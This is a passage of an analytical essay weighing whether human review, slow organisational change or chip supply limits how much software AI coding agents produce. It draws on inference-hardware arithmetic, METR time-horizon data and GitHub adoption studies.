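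Part of the argument applies Kremer's O-ring model, with people as the weakest performers. Extra intelligence can be valuable when an AI system works alone on a calculation, but people working with the system may not be able to use the improvement or even notice it. A developer who already struggles to read an agent's code will gain little from an agent that writes cleverer code.

Cowen also points to the cost disease, an effect described by William Baumol and William Bowen. When an industry becomes more productive, its products become cheaper, so industries that improve slowly account for a growing share of spending. Suppose people spend equal amounts on software and schooling, then software becomes ten times cheaper and they buy twice as much of it. They now spend a fifth as much on software as before, and if their spending on schooling stays the same, software's share of the total falls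 from 50% to 17%. Further improvements in software then matter less to the economy as a whole. Cowen notes that much of the American economy already consists of government and subsidised sectors, which he expects to adopt AI slowly and use it badly.

Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. An economy that grows by 2.5% a year instead of 2% is about 16% larger after 30 years, though few people would notice the difference from one year to the next. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three scenarios. In the lowest, which is close to Cowen's guess, AI adds slightly less than half a point by 2030. In the highest, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and the economy grows by 15% a year.

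Cowen also supports the low figure by pointing to the long steadiness of American growth, though he admits he can't fully explain it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked him what he would have told a farmer in 2000 BC who argued that bottlenecks would prevent an industrial revolution. The farmer would have been wrong to think it impossible, but it didn't happen for nearly four thousand years.

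### First use and deep use

AI may not follow electricity's timetable, because people adopted it much faster than earlier technologies. According to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after the first mass-market product appeared. Personal computers took three years to reach 20%.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that trying a tool is different from relying on it. Personal computers were expensive, while anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. The same study found that AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day.

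AI's effect on the economy depends on how many people use it, how much of their work they use it for, and how much it helps. If 41% of workers (the share in the survey that Mint cites) used it for 5% of their hours and became 25% more productive in those hours, total output per hour would rise by only about 0.5%. If they used it for half their hours, the gain would be about 5%.

This reply is convincing for most of the economy, where Carollo and colleagues found that most firms still used AI lightly or not at all. It is weaker for software, where many developers now work with agents all day. Light use can't explain why their companies release so little more software, so anyone who blames slow organisational change has to argue that the companies themselves have not yet changed enough.

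Some of the people building AI partly agree. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that AI could have a much greater economic impact even if the models stopped improving, and blamed friction and inertia inside companies for holding it back, according to Outlook India's *AI’s Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026).

### What each side expects of software firms

*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes software work as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, executing the plan, and delivering something for which engineers are accountable. AI has compressed the middle layer. In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan put each layer at roughly a third of the work. By Amdahl's formula, instant execution would then make the whole process at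 most 1.5 times as fast.

They therefore predict no mass layoffs of engineers, even if agents become perfect coders. Cheaper software should lead people to buy much more of it, and since someone must still specify each program and take responsibility for it, demand for engineers may grow. More of those engineers may work for companies outside the software industry. Employment figures are consistent with this so far. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by Federal Reserve economists which found that employment of American software engineers was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI.

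Their case for the outer layers rests on two limits that would remain after companies had finished reorganising. They argue that once agents can make a decision well, every competitor can delegate it, so people move on to harder decisions that still set a company apart. They also think society can choose to keep people accountable through law and professional norms, whatever agents become able to do. In expecting lasting limits, they are closer to the economists who regard human work as the bottleneck than to David, who described factories that eventually made large gains.

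People who expect faster change point to new companies. Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Narayanan, suggested that firms built around AI from the start might replace much of the human judgement that existing firms depend on. The history of electricity partly supports him, since the large gains came when firms could build new plants. A start-up has no old process to dismantle, and if it releases better software with fewer people, older companies will have to copy it or lose customers. But a start-up that sells to hospitals or banks still has to wait for them to change how they work.

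The two sides also expect different patterns in the data. If reorganisation is the main limit, companies that redesign their process should eventually outperform those that only buy agents, even when both use the same model, though they may look worse for the first year or two. If better models are enough, software releases should rise soon after each new generation of agents, including at companies that have changed little else.

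## The view that computing power is the limit

People who see compute as the limit think the supply of chips will determine how fast agents can write software, if it doesn't already. An agent needs time on a chip for every file it reads and every line it writes, and the world's supply of chips is limited. Economists who blame human work or slow reorganisation, by contrast, usually treat the agents' labour as almost free. In the layer model, for instance, a fully automated layer can grow for as long as the company can pay for more agents.

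Their argument gets stronger as agents get better at the work people still do. If agents could review code so well that nobody needed to read it, a company could run ten agents where it used to run one. Its output would then depend on how many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, it could afford to process. Computing power can matter even before then, because a company can use extra tokens to save its reviewers' time. For example, it can have five agents attempt the same change, test all five attempts and show a person only the best.

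Heavy users can increase their demand much faster than manufacturers can supply chips. OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their spending on coding agents about every month, valued at the prices outside customers pay, according to *Data Insights*, a series from the research organisation Epoch AI. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter takes nine months to double. Monthly doubling can't last, because it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year. The researchers also have little reason to economise, since they don't pay the bill. But companies that do pay are also increasing their spending quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

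### Why agents use so many tokens

A chatbot usually answers a question from a few thousand tokens of text. A coding agent works in steps, and at each step the model reads its whole context, made up of the instructions, the files opened so far, the results of earlier tests and everything it has already written. It then writes a short command, such as one to run a test, and the result is added to the context for the next step.

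Suppose an agent building the invoice feature starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and takes 50 steps, each of which adds 2,000 tokens. Over the 50 steps, the model processes 3.45 million input tokens, of which only 118,000 are new. If it writes 400 tokens at each step, its output totals 20,000 tokens.

In real sessions, input can outweigh output even more. For *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) built a test from 393 Claude Code sessions recorded at their company, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. When they replayed the sessions on the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. One request in ten had more than 272,000 tokens of input. SemiAnalysis staff are probably heavier users than most. According to NVIDIA, requests average about 27,000 tokens in a rival test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which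 is built on agents fixing problems in public code.

Agents also start other agents. A main agent may send one helper to search the code and another to write tests, and each helper starts with its own context. Failed tests lead to further attempts, and a company that runs five attempts in parallel pays for all five. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, showing that agentic work uses 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. DataCenterNews reported that programming's share of requests on OpenRouter rose from 11% to about 50% within a year.

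### What the chips do with a request

A model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training. Chips must move these weights from memory to their calculating units to use them. Inference has two stages that strain different parts of the hardware.

In the first stage, prefill, the chips process all the input tokens together. They store the intermediate results in a "KV cache" so the model doesn't have to reprocess the same text for every token it writes. Each time the chips read the weights from memory, they use them for thousands of tokens, so they spend most of this stage on arithmetic.

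In the second stage, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to move the weights again and the cache too, but they do little arithmetic with them. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move from memory to the calculating units, therefore determines the speed.

Operators make decoding cheaper by serving many users in one batch. A single trip of the weights then produces a token for every user. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works this out for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion weights. The weights take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can move 576,000 gigabytes a second, so each trip takes about 0.87 milliseconds, and an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 trips. Each user with 8,000 tokens of input adds about 0.5 milliseconds of cache traffic and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic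 over the whole answer. The rack can do arithmetic for some requests while it moves data for others, so only the slower of the two matters:

time for one batch = the larger of (869 + 0.5*B*) and 1.5*B* milliseconds

where *B* is the number of users in the batch. By this formula, one user would get an answer in 0.87 seconds and 100 users would each get one in 0.92 seconds, so the rack's output rises almost a hundredfold at little cost to anyone. The gains stop at about 870 users, when the arithmetic takes as long as the data movement. After that, each additional user only slows the others down.

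The rack reaches its limit with far fewer users when inputs are long. The model compares every input token with the ones before it, so doubling the input roughly quadruples this part of the arithmetic. With 25,000 tokens of input instead of 8,000, the limit is 130 users.

An operator can avoid most of the arithmetic by keeping the cache from one step of an agent's work to the next. In the invoice example, the chips would then not have to process about 97% of the input again. But the cache has to fit in memory. Quilici and colleagues measured how much of the input was already in fast memory on two eight-chip servers. The server with B300 chips had room for about 43 million tokens of cache, and the share was 91% with 384 sessions running. The server with B200 chips had room for 22 million tokens, and the share was 73% with 196 sessions. B300 chips have only 50% more memory, but they left room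 for nearly twice as much cache because the model's weights take up the same space on both servers, so nearly all the extra memory is free for users' contexts.

Anthropic found that its agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person. A waiting agent needs no arithmetic, but its cache takes up fast memory unless the operator moves it to slower memory or deletes it. If the operator deletes it, the chips must process the whole context again when the person answers.

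Better software can get more output from the same rack. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the large model's weights are read from memory once instead of several times. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

### Supply against demand

To estimate how much text the world's chips could produce, Epoch AI assumed that every GB200 and GB300 chip sold by the end of 2025 ran Kimi K2.6. These 3.4 million chips have about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI also assumed that each user received at least 35 tokens a second and that each answer was 1,000 tokens long. In 111 test runs, chips achieved about 65% of their stated arithmetic speed and 30% of their stated memory bandwidth. Allowing for this imperfect hardware and software reduced the estimated output of a rack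 from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

The possible output falls sharply as the input gets longer, from 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input to 6 billion with 25,000 and 500 million with 128,000. If each answer is generated at 35 tokens a second, 500 million tokens a second would support only 14 million answers at once, less than one for every two of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers.

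Epoch AI based its estimate of demand on the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or perhaps 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly let some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens at Kimi's prices. About 47% of developers used AI daily in 2025. Together they would need about 200 million output tokens a second if each used as many as the average Meta employee, or 4 billion if each used Apple's full allowance.

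Demand also seems to be growing faster than supply. The number of tokens Google processes has risen about tenfold in a year, and so has an estimate for all providers. Epoch AI projects that the capacity of the world's chips will grow 3.4-fold a year. The table shows how long demand would take to overtake supply if both rates continued.

| Input per request | Supply (output tokens a second) | Demand starts at 200 million | Demand starts at 4 billion |
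|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 5 months |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 10 months | Already 8 times supply |

So the same estimates are consistent with a severe shortage now and with no shortage until 2030. The supply estimates are firmer than the demand estimates because they are based on chip sales and measured speeds, but they leave out 60% of the world's computing power and assume that none of the rest is used for training.

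The high figure for demand is hard to believe at current prices. If 14 million developers each spent $300 every working day, they would spend more than $1 trillion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth*. Apple's $300 was also the most that some engineers could spend, and few people spend their whole allowance every day. But the low figure could soon be out of date, because the number of developers doesn't limit demand if one developer can run dozens of agents.

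The tenfold growth is weak evidence too. A token count gives the same weight to a line from a tiny model that summarises search results as to a line from the largest coding model, though the second may need many times more computing. If most of the growth came from small models, demand for chips grew much less than tenfold. The count could also understate demand, because coding requests have become longer and the best models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that Kimi K2.6 is much smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Quilici and colleagues put Claude Fable 5 in the same range as a later Kimi model with 2.8 trillion weights.

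The long-context figure is also too pessimistic for agents. Epoch AI's model assumed that no request reused earlier context, so the chips had to process all 128,000 input tokens each time. Yet its conversion of Apple's budget into tokens assumed that 80% of the input came from a cache. An agent that returns to the same context 50 times needs far less computation than 50 unrelated requests of the same length. I would therefore put more weight on the middle row of the table than on the last.

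An agent benchmark gives a rough check on that middle row. Nvidia reported that one GB300 chip could run 57.5 coding agents at once on DeepSeek V4 Pro, against 1.4 for the older H200, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. At that rate, the 1.5 million GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could run about 86 million agents, nearly three for every software engineer. Nvidia tuned the software for the test, and ordinary operators will run fewer agents per chip. Still, the chips can run tens of millions of agents, so computing power is not yet an obvious limit on software production unless each developer wants many agents or insists on the largest models.

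### What efficiency gains do to demand

Companies can also switch to smaller models as those improve. The cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Even at the lowest of those rates, a task would cost about a ninth as much a year later. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the world could soon run nearly 2 billion agents on cheap models, though that figure is an upper bound.

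Lower costs don't necessarily reduce the need for chips, because people find new uses for cheap agents. If a company needs a tenth of the compute for each task but runs 20 times as many tasks, it needs twice as many chips. It may start checking every change for security flaws or rewriting old programs that were too expensive to rewrite before. But this extra work tends to be worth less than the original work, so a company that runs short of compute can ration it and lose little.

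Cheap models are probably worse substitutes for expensive ones in coding than in any other use. Their extra mistakes take up reviewers' time, which usually costs more than the tokens. Epoch AI therefore expects that in a shortage the largest models would go to the most productive uses, such as coding, while everyday users would move to smaller ones. Software companies would then pay more for agents but would be among the last to lose access to them.

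### A faster measure of supply

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of AI chip performance that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). On 18 November, Li reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, by this index, capacity for running agents, across all AI chips sold to date, grew 4.6-fold in a year. The chips' peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a common measure of compute, grew only 2.6-fold.

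The 3.4-fold and 4.6-fold growth figures describe different work, so they don't show that supply growth has accelerated. In May, Epoch AI assumed fresh input for every request, which makes arithmetic speed important. The November index assumes that each agent already has 262,000 tokens in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones, according to an account on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). That work depends much more on memory and the links between chips, where newer chips have improved most.

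The two figures also cover different periods and chips. The 3.4-fold figure is a long-run projection for one model on Nvidia's Blackwell family, which includes the GB200 and GB300. The 4.6-fold figure covers chips of every make and compares the second quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025, a year in which buyers moved from Nvidia's older Hopper chips to Blackwell. By the index, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, a Hopper chip, but the next step, to Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, will bring only a factor of 2.2. Koparkar advertises up to 30 times the throughput for that same step, but her figure is per megawatt rather than per chip and describes the most favourable case.

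Total capacity is likely to grow more slowly. According to iXBT, the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. If sales keep growing at that pace, total capacity will eventually grow 3.3-fold a year as well. The index also measures what the hardware could do in theory. When Epoch AI tested the index with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted output.

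Even 4.6-fold growth is less than half the tenfold growth in tokens. Using it in the table would delay each crossing by about 40%, from 3.2 years to 4.4 in one case and from 10 months to 14 in another. The new measure weakens the argument for an imminent shortage, but the uncertainty about demand is much larger than the correction.

### Who has the chips

The companies that make the leading coding agents use only part of the world's supply of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated the computing power five developers had in December 2025, measured in equivalent Nvidia H100 chips.

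| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they had about 6 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's working total at roughly 16 million, or 12 million if chips take longer to install. The rest probably went to smaller AI companies, open models, systems that work with images or biological data, and programs that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Meta, for example, used about half its chips for such programs in mid-2025.

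The leading developers also divide their chips between customers and research. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users and half for research and training, according to Epoch AI, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Moving all its research chips to customers would have roughly doubled its capacity to serve them. With demand growing tenfold a year, that would have covered less than four months of growth and left OpenAI without a new model.

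OpenAI and Anthropic can for a while increase their computing power faster than the world's stock of chips grows, by outbidding the other users who hold much of the supply. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies started with 20% of the total and kept growing that much faster than the world, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow little faster than total chip production, and would find it much harder to overcome a chip shortage by paying more.

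## The view that the bottlenecks will soon give way

Some AI developers and forecasters accept that human review, slow organisations and scarce chips limit software production today, but expect better models to remove most of these limits within a few years. The best known is Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he described a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's cognitive abilities and wrote that AI might be only one to two years away from building its own successors without human help. He also acknowledged that powerful AI could be "considerably further out".

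In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which coding agents speed up AI research until they surpass human researchers. The group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, now expects this "intelligence explosion" in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 is somewhat below 50%, lower than the group's estimate.

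Some people who want full automation don't expect it soon. The founders of Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents, want to automate all work. But when they started the company in April 2025, two of them told Dwarkesh Patel that AI able to replace remote workers was probably decades away.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei acknowledged several bottlenecks, including slow experiments, missing data and human institutions. He expected them to hold AI back heavily at first, but thought AI would find ways around them over time.

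### Four ways around the bottlenecks

Agents can take over the later stages of the work. In January 2026 OpenAI's researchers used agents mainly to write code, but by August they also relied on them heavily for technical help and for watching training runs. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had failed, but attendance fell during the year and one team stopped holding them. This human bottleneck eased without a reorganisation. But high-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents did.

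In the layered model of Demirer and colleagues, the cap on output disappears only if agents take over every human stage, but it can rise a long way before then. Suppose agents can do a share *s* of the work in unlimited quantity and the elasticity of substitution is 0.25. If people keep their existing jobs, output can grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *s*) raised to the power 1/3. If everyone moves to the remaining work and does it equally well, the power rises to 4/3.

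| Share of work that agents do | Largest output if people keep their jobs | Largest output if everyone moves to the remaining work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 75% | 1.6 times | 6.3 times |
| 90% | 2.2 times | 22 times |
| 99% | 4.6 times | 460 times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

In the middle column, most of the increase comes when the last few per cent of the work is automated, which explains how gains can look small for years and then arrive quickly. The last column favours Amodei's side more, because output could grow enormously while people still did a tenth of the work. But it assumes that a company could turn nearly all its staff into capable reviewers and planners and would never run out of chips.

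New firms could also displace slow ones, and a software company's customers may be among its new competitors. An organisation that builds its own tool doesn't have to wait for a vendor to change its practices. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey with 1,719 responses from 97 countries, in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functions with coding agents. The market as a whole doesn't show such a shift yet. Purchased software's share of American investment rose, and installations of the commercial products the paper tracked grew. Agents mainly reduce the cost of writing the first version, and the customer still has to check it, move data into it, maintain it and deal with the consequences when it fails.

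The comparison with electric factories may also be too pessimistic if firms can manage agents like employees. A factory had to change its layout to get the most from electric motors, whereas an agent that reads the company's documents, takes tasks from the issue tracker and asks questions can fit into an organisation designed for people. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an OpenAI survey preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. But in the six months before OpenAI's September report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

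Better models make each task cheaper. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) estimated that the cost of a given level of intelligence was falling about 40-fold a year, within the 9-fold to 900-fold range that Epoch AI found.

Lower prices help less when agents stop finding improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a July 2026 comparison by METR of what people and agents had to spend to speed up the training of a small language model. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. Agents were more cost-effective only on small budgets, up to about $3,300 for the best model, and two older models made no real progress. METR tested the agents on a program that volunteers had already made more than 20 times as fast, so the easy improvements were gone.

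### The trend in task length

Much of the confidence in fast deployment comes from a chart by METR, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method behind it. METR gives agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks. It fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the time a person needs for a task that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. It measures how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long it can work alone, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

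*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the horizon grew from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last estimate had a wide range, 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of METR's hardest tasks.

In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) updated the chart with much longer tasks. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the best models could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had put the doubling time since 2023 at about 4.3 months. If the newer pace continued,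 models would manage a month's work by mid-2027 and a year's work by summer 2028. However, the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates.

Even forecasters who believed in the trend have been too cautious. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published in March 2026, describes a forecast that AI's time horizon on tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance of exceeding about 40 hours, or about a working week. Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours by February.

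The same people also point to signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't examine the part most relevant to the dispute. Anthropic had also been spending more, and the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, cited by Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

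### From half the time to dependable work

A firm can't hand over week-long projects to an agent that fails at half of them. In METR's method, the chance of success at a task of length *t* is roughly

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes but the 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. Those two numbers imply a *b* of about 0.58. The same curve then gives a horizon of about two minutes at 95% success and seven seconds at 99%. These are rough extrapolations, since METR has too few short tasks to measure such high reliability, but they show how much a demand for dependable results can shrink the work a firm can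 delegate. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to the chart on these grounds.

METR replies that the 80% horizon has grown about as fast as the 50% one, so the tasks that models complete reliably are shorter but are lengthening at a similar rate. Claude Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of about 4 hours in early 2026, roughly nine times that of Opus 4.5, though METR had enlarged its set of tasks between the two measurements. Failures also tend to cluster in particular tasks. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A team that learns which tasks an agent always gets right can delegate those with some confidence.

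The value of an unreliable agent also depends on how long its work takes to check. The table applies three of the success rates that OpenAI reported in November to a task that would take a person four hours. It assumes that instructing the agent and checking the result takes half an hour, and that a person redoes the task from scratch if the agent fails.

| Agent's success rate | Where OpenAI measured it | Average human time |
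|---|---|---|
| 79% | Monitoring training runs | 1.3 hours |
| 46% | All research tasks of two to four hours | 2.7 hours |
| 25% | Writing code that serves models | 3.5 hours |

If instructing and checking took two hours instead, delegating at a 46% success rate would take 4.2 hours of human time, more than doing the job by hand. The rise in that rate from 23% in March therefore helps a great deal where checking is quick, but much less where a reviewer has to reconstruct what the agent did. TechRadar reported that agents also succeeded more often at communication (69%) and analysis (58%) than at building research infrastructure (43%). They were therefore better at some of the work around the code than at the engineering itself.

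Real tasks are harder than METR's, which come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. A person who takes METR's test has about as much background as a new hire, so a professional who knows the project would often finish sooner. Naam calculates from the companies' internal data that agents succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart give times 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The 16-minute figure for OpenAI already includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests.

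A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so agents would close it in about 18 months if their performance on real tasks improved as fast as METR's trend. Naam's stronger evidence against the forecast is that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. But the comparison covers only a few months, and researchers choose which tasks to delegate. The success rates understate progress if researchers delegate vaguer and harder tasks as agents improve, and overstate it if they learn to delegate what agents do well. OpenAI warned that changes in delegation might explain part of the rise.

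### Judgement, and work outside AI companies

Agents do worst on tasks where success can't be checked automatically, such as deciding what to build. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, describes a longer trial. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers, and the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had proposed promising directions but soon dropped them because of poor data, and they spent less than half of their budget for model use. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but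 that can't explain why the agents spent so little.

Agents also fell short on real work at the research organisation Epoch AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks taken from that work. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

These weaknesses are shrinking, which is the main reply from those who expect fast deployment. A year before METR's November update, every model's test designs were "clearly below the bar", but those of Claude Opus 5.5 have since reached "borderline above". When OpenAI's pretraining researchers named the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, all of them had come from people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the researchers had developed some ideas in conversation with the company's agent, and one researcher credited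 the agent with key insights. Mechanize's founders hope to train models directly in the missing skills, using simulated jobs with interruptions, colleagues and changing priorities.

Success at AI companies may not carry over to a bank or a hospital. OpenAI's researchers know the agents' weaknesses unusually well and don't pay for using them, and a failed experiment mostly wastes computing power and time. A bank that released a faulty payment system could lose its customers' money. METR's tasks rarely penalize a single mistake, as Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph*, so they provide little evidence about such work. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* also doubts that a new record will persuade companies to hand over control.

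In the AI Futures Project's scenario, agents first speed up research inside AI companies, and the resulting models are good enough to overcome resistance elsewhere. An intelligence explosion is therefore possible while most firms, including banks and hospitals, still use AI lightly, so hospital software won't necessarily improve at the same time. OpenAI concedes that bottlenecks will persist even in its own research. It expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time, and overall progress to be slower than the growth in agent use suggests.

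Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility but warns against treating it as the baseline, because small changes in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a long way. Governments or companies might also choose to slow down, which Amodei now argues for. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, Amodei's latest essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*, sets out what AI legislation should contain and what Anthropic has already done without it.

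## How much AI-written code becomes software that people use

The largest study of AI's effect on software releases and use, by Demirer and colleagues, covers tools that developers adopted up to December 2025 and finds a modest rise in releases. If the bottlenecks were already easing, developers would release much more software and people would use more of it.

### Comparing developers with and without AI

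Demirer and colleagues combined GitHub's public records with confidential Microsoft data on who used Copilot and when. For other tools, they looked for traces in public projects, such as the CLAUDE.md file in which Claude Code users often keep instructions for the agent, or the labels that OpenAI's Codex puts on the branches it works on.

They paired each adopter with a developer who had opened a pull request around the same date one year earlier and had made a similar number of commits in the preceding weeks. They matched on date because people tend to try new tools when they are busy. The researchers used developers from a year earlier because many who seemed not to use AI in 2025 were probably using it privately, and comparing adopters with them would have made the tools look less useful than they were.

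They then measured how much each person's weekly output rose above their own earlier average. The table shows the results for 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting was over.

| Output | Autocomplete | Agent supervised in real time | Agent working alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
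| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | No separate estimate | 1.3 times |

The last column adds up effects that the researchers measured on different people. Some started using autocomplete in 2022 and others started using agents in 2025, so the researchers didn't observe anyone going from no AI to a 17-fold increase in code.

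The percentages are also averages of individual developers' increases, and total output probably grew less. Suppose one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another from 100 to 110. The average increase is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. Weighting each quarter by its earlier number of commits lowers the 109% in the table to about 70%. If releases follow the same pattern, their total rose by less than 20%.

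Busy periods could still explain part of the gains, so Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two tools without AI. People who bought GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, soon went back to roughly their old number of commits. People who started using Docker, which packages a program so that it runs the same way on any machine, still made 23% more commits after 21 to 30 weeks. Even if that 23% increase came entirely from being busy, supervised agents would still have raised commits by 86%.

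The result for releases is less certain. Docker users published 12% more releases, compared with 10% more for autocomplete users and 20% more for users of supervised agents. Subtracting Docker's 12% leaves about 8% for the agents, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to 18%. This probably subtracts too much, because Docker may help people release software, and some who adopted it in 2025 were surely using AI as well. Even so, the evidence for a large rise in code is much stronger than the evidence for any rise in releases.

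However, the study leaves out developers' first releases. It measures percentage change, which can't be calculated for people who had released nothing in the weeks before adoption, so only about 2,800 of the 17,000 Claude Code adopters remained. If agents mainly help people who had never finished a program before, the study misses much of their effect.

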